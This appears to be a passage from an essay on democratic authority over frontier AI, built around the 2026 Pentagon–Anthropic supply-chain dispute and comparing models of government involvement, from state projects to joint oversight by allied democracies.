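The weakness of Ball's proposal is that a company can refuse to join. The company with the most dangerous plans may have the most to lose from an inspection, and protection from lawsuits gives it no reason to reduce the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. Competition between certifiers could also lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Ball includes safeguards against falling standards, but the government would have to enforce them, which requires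 some of the expertise and independence that he doubts it has.

If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the patients could lose their claim against the company, even though they had no part in the bargain. Congress could decide that this was worthwhile, as it did in 1957 when it limited nuclear companies' liability for accidents. But those companies still needed a licence to run their reactors, while an AI company that declined Ball's offer could keep building without one.

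## Government direction of AI companies

A company that needs a licence still chooses its own projects, but some people want governments to direct AI companies or take them over. If the problem with these companies is that nobody elected their leaders, putting elected leaders in charge looks like an obvious remedy. The closest thing to a test of this idea came in early 2026, when the Pentagon tried to change the terms on which Anthropic sold it Claude.

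### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude or enforce the limits by technical means.

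In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on the 26th in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

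At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close".

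Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company under the narrower law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. She found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

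On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority read a broader 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product so it stops working for the military, whatever their motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, who thought Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on use.

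The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the wider bans are blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree.

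### Which decisions belonged to whom

Hegseth appealed to democracy, writing that the president and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, the only group to file a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, also published a response to Lin's ruling. In it, the institute's Joel Thayer made the same argument more carefully. He said a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

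Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the two limits by arguing that today's models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, and that mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and offered to help it switch.

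A customer should want to hear the argument about reliability from a manufacturer. The argument about surveillance is harder to defend as a claim to authority, because Anthropic was anticipating what Congress would forbid if it took up the issue. But a company needs much less authority to refuse a sale than to impose a risk. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and a seller has no real veto over a customer who can buy elsewhere.

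The Pentagon replied that it might not be able to switch suppliers in the middle of a battle. Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Lin found no evidence for this, since Anthropic cannot alter a model once the military has installed it. The Washington majority answered that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials phoned to ask. An officer who has to phone a company in an emergency has reason to complain, but the Pentagon could have avoided this by buying a different model for those two purposes.

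The Pentagon could reasonably claim the right to choose its suppliers, and Anthropic the right to choose what to sell. Hegseth went beyond choosing suppliers when he tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military, and Lin found that the law gave him no such power.

### Altman on elected governments and "unelected private companies"

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after Trump's order. Altman defended it in a public Q&A on X. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) describes him as believing that "a democratically elected government" should outrank "unelected private companies". *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman was surprised how many critics trusted technology executives more than officials who answer, at least in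 theory, to Congress and voters. He also said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely.

Altman's view fits the mandate thesis better than Amodei's refusal does, at least on the surface. Altman also deserves credit for opposing the designation of his rival as a supply chain risk, which he called a very bad decision.

Altman still keeps some decisions for himself. He promised not to help with mass surveillance even if it became legal, because he thinks it would violate the Constitution. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but wrote existing laws and policies into the contract, and it plans to run software that blocks forbidden requests. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the extra restrictions "window dressing". But if the software works as OpenAI describes, it will give the company more control over the military's use of AI than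 Anthropic ever had, because Anthropic could rely only on a contract clause. The two companies seem to differ more in how openly they refuse than in who they think should decide.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* asks which government Altman means because OpenAI operates in most of the world's countries, including Canada, which Trump has threatened to annex. If Altman's principle applies generally, Canada's elected government should also be more powerful than OpenAI, and it may want something different from what the U.S. government wants.

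Even within the United States, deferring to the executive is different from having a democratic mandate. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and on 9 January Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring such a term in all its AI contracts. Hegseth is an appointee, Congress had not voted on the demand, and it had not decided any election. On 27 February he ordered contractors to cut off Anthropic, an order that a judge later found unlawful. The courts and Congress are as much a part of American democracy as the president, and an official can act against the wishes of both.

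Congress may soon play a larger role. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, though Trump may resist it. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei responded on 30 November with an essay proposing principles for such a law. If Congress, after open debate, passed an act specifying which systems companies may build, it would come much closer to a mandate than anything Hegseth ordered.

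### An order to use AI and an order to build it

Nobody in the dispute asked Anthropic to stop building Claude. On 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order, the company announced a more powerful model called Mythos, and several federal agencies were soon using it or discussing how to. Trump took away one of Anthropic's customers in an afternoon, but he did not affect the risk that Anthropic describes to its investors, and apparently did not try to.

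Suppose a navy buys engines from a factory whose furnace has a 1% chance of destroying the surrounding town each time the owner lights it. The navy buys the first engine after it is finished, so the purchase cannot have authorised the owner to light the furnace. The navy then orders ten more. If the owner hasn't told the navy about the danger, the order doesn't authorise the risk, because the navy doesn't know about it. If the navy's minister reads a report on the furnace and orders the engines anyway, the owner can say that a public official accepted the risk, but the minister may not have had the right to accept it for the townspeople.

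The Pentagon's contracts resemble the purchase of the first engine. Anthropic decided to build frontier models in 2021, three years before any defence agency used them. The $200 million agreement was for integrating AI into the Pentagon's work, and its maximum value is about 0.14% of what Anthropic has raised from private investors, so the government hardly funded the models' development. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could have said that the government forced it to supply Claude for surveillance, but not that the government forced it to train Claude.

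One of the five conditions for a mandate is that the approval covers building the technology as well as using it, and an order for Claude does not meet that condition. The best reply is that a customer who depends on a product also wants the next version. The Washington judges made this point when they wrote that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Officials who keep ordering better models must know that somebody has to build them, and by now they can read about the danger in Anthropic's own filings. They therefore seem to share responsibility for the risk, but that is different from giving permission. Bush at least warned senior officials about the danger of the bomb project's reactors before Roosevelt approved the full programme. Nothing in Lin's detailed account of the Anthropic negotiations suggests that anyone at the Pentagon weighed a chance of human extinction and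 decided to accept it.

### Four ways a state could take part

Governments have begun, proposed or tried several closer arrangements with AI companies. These arrangements differ in who gives the orders, who pays, who owns the result and who is accountable for it.

| Form | Who orders | Who pays | Who owns | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | The president orders a scientific platform; companies order their own models | Taxpayers for the platform, investors for the models | The government owns its laboratories; companies own their models | Officials to the president and Congress; companies to shareholders |
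| Public ownership | Managers, unless the public's shares give it control | Investors, and taxpayers if the state buys its shares | The public, wholly or in part | Managers to whoever votes the public's shares |
| Full state project | The president or Congress | Taxpayers | The government | Officials to the president, Congress and voters |
| Allied partnership | Several governments, by agreement | Governments and private investors | Shared among them | Managers to a joint board; each government to its own voters |

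President Trump began the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and use them to train AI for research. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The following month, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The platform is a state commission, because a president ordered it and public officials direct it. The commission doesn't cover the partners' own frontier models, which they had started before the order and would go on building without it, so a company's place in the Genesis Mission doesn't give it public authority for its riskiest work.

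Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership of AI companies, having long argued that AI's gains should go to ordinary people and not to a few billionaires. This would address a real complaint by giving the people who bear the risk a share of the profits. How much authority public ownership would supply depends on whether the public's shares carry control. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no seat on the board and promised to vote with the directors on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic would leave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, making the same decisions as before. A controlling stake would let officials stop a training run, but it would also give the Treasury a financial reason to let the run continue. Voters who received a yearly dividend from AI might become more willing to tolerate its dangers, as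 might employees who own shares.

A full state project would be the most complete form of government direction. Like the Manhattan Project, it would have a government order and public money, direction and ownership. It might also lack accountability, as the Manhattan Project did. A president could start one with a secret order and brief a few congressional leaders, and most of the public would learn of it afterwards, if at all.

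Congress could hold hearings before starting a state AI project, pass an act that sets the acceptable level of risk, and have the funding expire after each election unless the new Congress renewed it. For Americans, such a project could have a stronger mandate than any AI company has or the Manhattan Project had. But these steps would take time, and supporters of a state project usually want to move fast.

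The allied form has a precedent in Intelsat, which eleven governments set up in 1964 to run a global satellite communications network. Each government chose a public or private body to put up its share of the money. The American member was Comsat, a private company that Congress had created. It began with about 61% of the shares, but its portion fell as other countries joined. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, who study how the world might handle advanced AI, have suggested Intelsat as a model for building AGI. Intelsat shows that governments can share control of a technology that one of them dominates. But a faulty satellite endangers hardly anyone, so Intelsat's members never had to agree on how much risk of human extinction to accept.

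### Too much power in one place

The main objection to state control is that a government already has an army, a police force and the power to tax. If it misuses AI, it may also control the prosecutors who could charge a company for the same misuse. Altman shares some of this worry. He said he was terrified of companies acting as if they had more power than the government, and in the same session he said he would also be terrified of a government that decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

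The two uses that Anthropic refused illustrate the danger. Scarry argued that people can restrain a government by refusing to fight for it. A government with reliable autonomous weapons would need far fewer soldiers, and one that used AI to watch its citizens would need fewer informers and analysts. In both cases, fewer people would be in a position where their refusal mattered. Amodei also wrote that autonomous weapons cannot be relied on for the critical judgment that trained troops exercise every day.

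The dispute also shows what the public would lose if the government owned the AI developers. Lin could rule on the Pentagon's behaviour because Anthropic was a separate company and was willing to sue. Civil liberties groups, retired officers, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic. In a state project, the same dispute would have been between officials and probably classified, and an employee who objected might have had no rival laboratory to move to. Courts also defer to the government on military matters. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it stressed its reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active war.

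Supporters of a state project can answer that private power is concentrated too, and harder to remove. Amodei runs Anthropic for as long as its board and trustees let him, whereas Trump has to leave office in January 2029. This is a good argument for keeping a final public say over AI companies, but a weaker one for merging them with the state, because a president who controlled the most capable AI might find it easier to stay in office after his term ended.

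### Whether a state project would speed up the race

A government could slow the race at home by combining the companies. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, each of five builders had a 20% chance of wrongly judging a project safe, so the chance that at least one would go ahead was 67%. If the state merged them into one project that was as likely to err as each builder was, the chance would drop to 20%. Governments can also make treaties with each other, which companies cannot.

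But a national project may frighten a foreign rival into starting its own. Two projects with the same 20% error rate would have a 36% chance of at least one mistake, which is worse than 20% but still much better than 67%. Secrecy and hurry would have to raise each project's error rate to about 43% to cancel the benefit completely. That is a large increase, but it may be possible if each government believes the other is about to gain a decisive military advantage. The calculation also leaves out Chinese companies, which are already building frontier AI and would still exist after the US government merged its own companies.

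Hadshar and Tom Davidson have compared having one Western AI project with having several. They think a single project could either intensify or ease the race, and they worry more about concentrated power. That seems about right, but the bomb project gives some reason for pessimism about the race. By the end of 1942, Bush already thought the work should perhaps continue after the war. A government that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and told its generals to rely on it may find stopping as hard as any company does.

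### Joint oversight by several democracies

In a September 2026 interview quoted in The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026), Amodei suggested "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments as an answer to the danger of concentrated power. After his experience with the Pentagon six months earlier, he had practical reason to worry about leaving AI to a single government.

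Joint oversight has a clear advantage over a purely American project. If Britain and Japan could each veto a dangerous training run, neither an American president nor Amodei could order it alone. Joint oversight would also represent more of the people at risk. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 1.1 billion people, or around 13% of humanity. Adding India would raise that to about 31%. Most people outside the deciding countries would still have no say, including everyone in China and nearly everyone in Africa, but the group deciding for them would be larger and more varied than American voters.

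Much would depend on the voting rule. If every member had a veto, a single cautious government could block a project that the others thought would save lives. If a majority decided, Canadians could be exposed to a risk that their government had voted against. A vote weighted by money, as at Intelsat, would give the United States most of the power at first. The veto seems best for a risk of extinction, since a wrong refusal can usually be corrected later, though a member could also use its veto to bargain for something unrelated.

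An alliance of democracies can also act undemocratically. Roosevelt and Churchill both led elected governments when they made the Quebec Agreement, which gave Britain a veto over the use of the bomb, and they kept it from nearly all their legislators. Ministers who met in private to approve AI training runs would repeat that secrecy, even if more countries took part. To act democratically, they would need their parliaments to see the risk estimates, vote on the scheme and be able to withdraw from it.

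Amodei thought a "kill switch" for AI might be workable, but he was not sure that governments could agree even to limit the speed of AI progress, because the military advantage of pulling ahead is so large. The same doubt applies to joint oversight, which would require the United States to let its allies hold back American companies. The United States accepted a limit of that kind once, when it wanted British help with the bomb, but Britain gave up its veto in January 1948.
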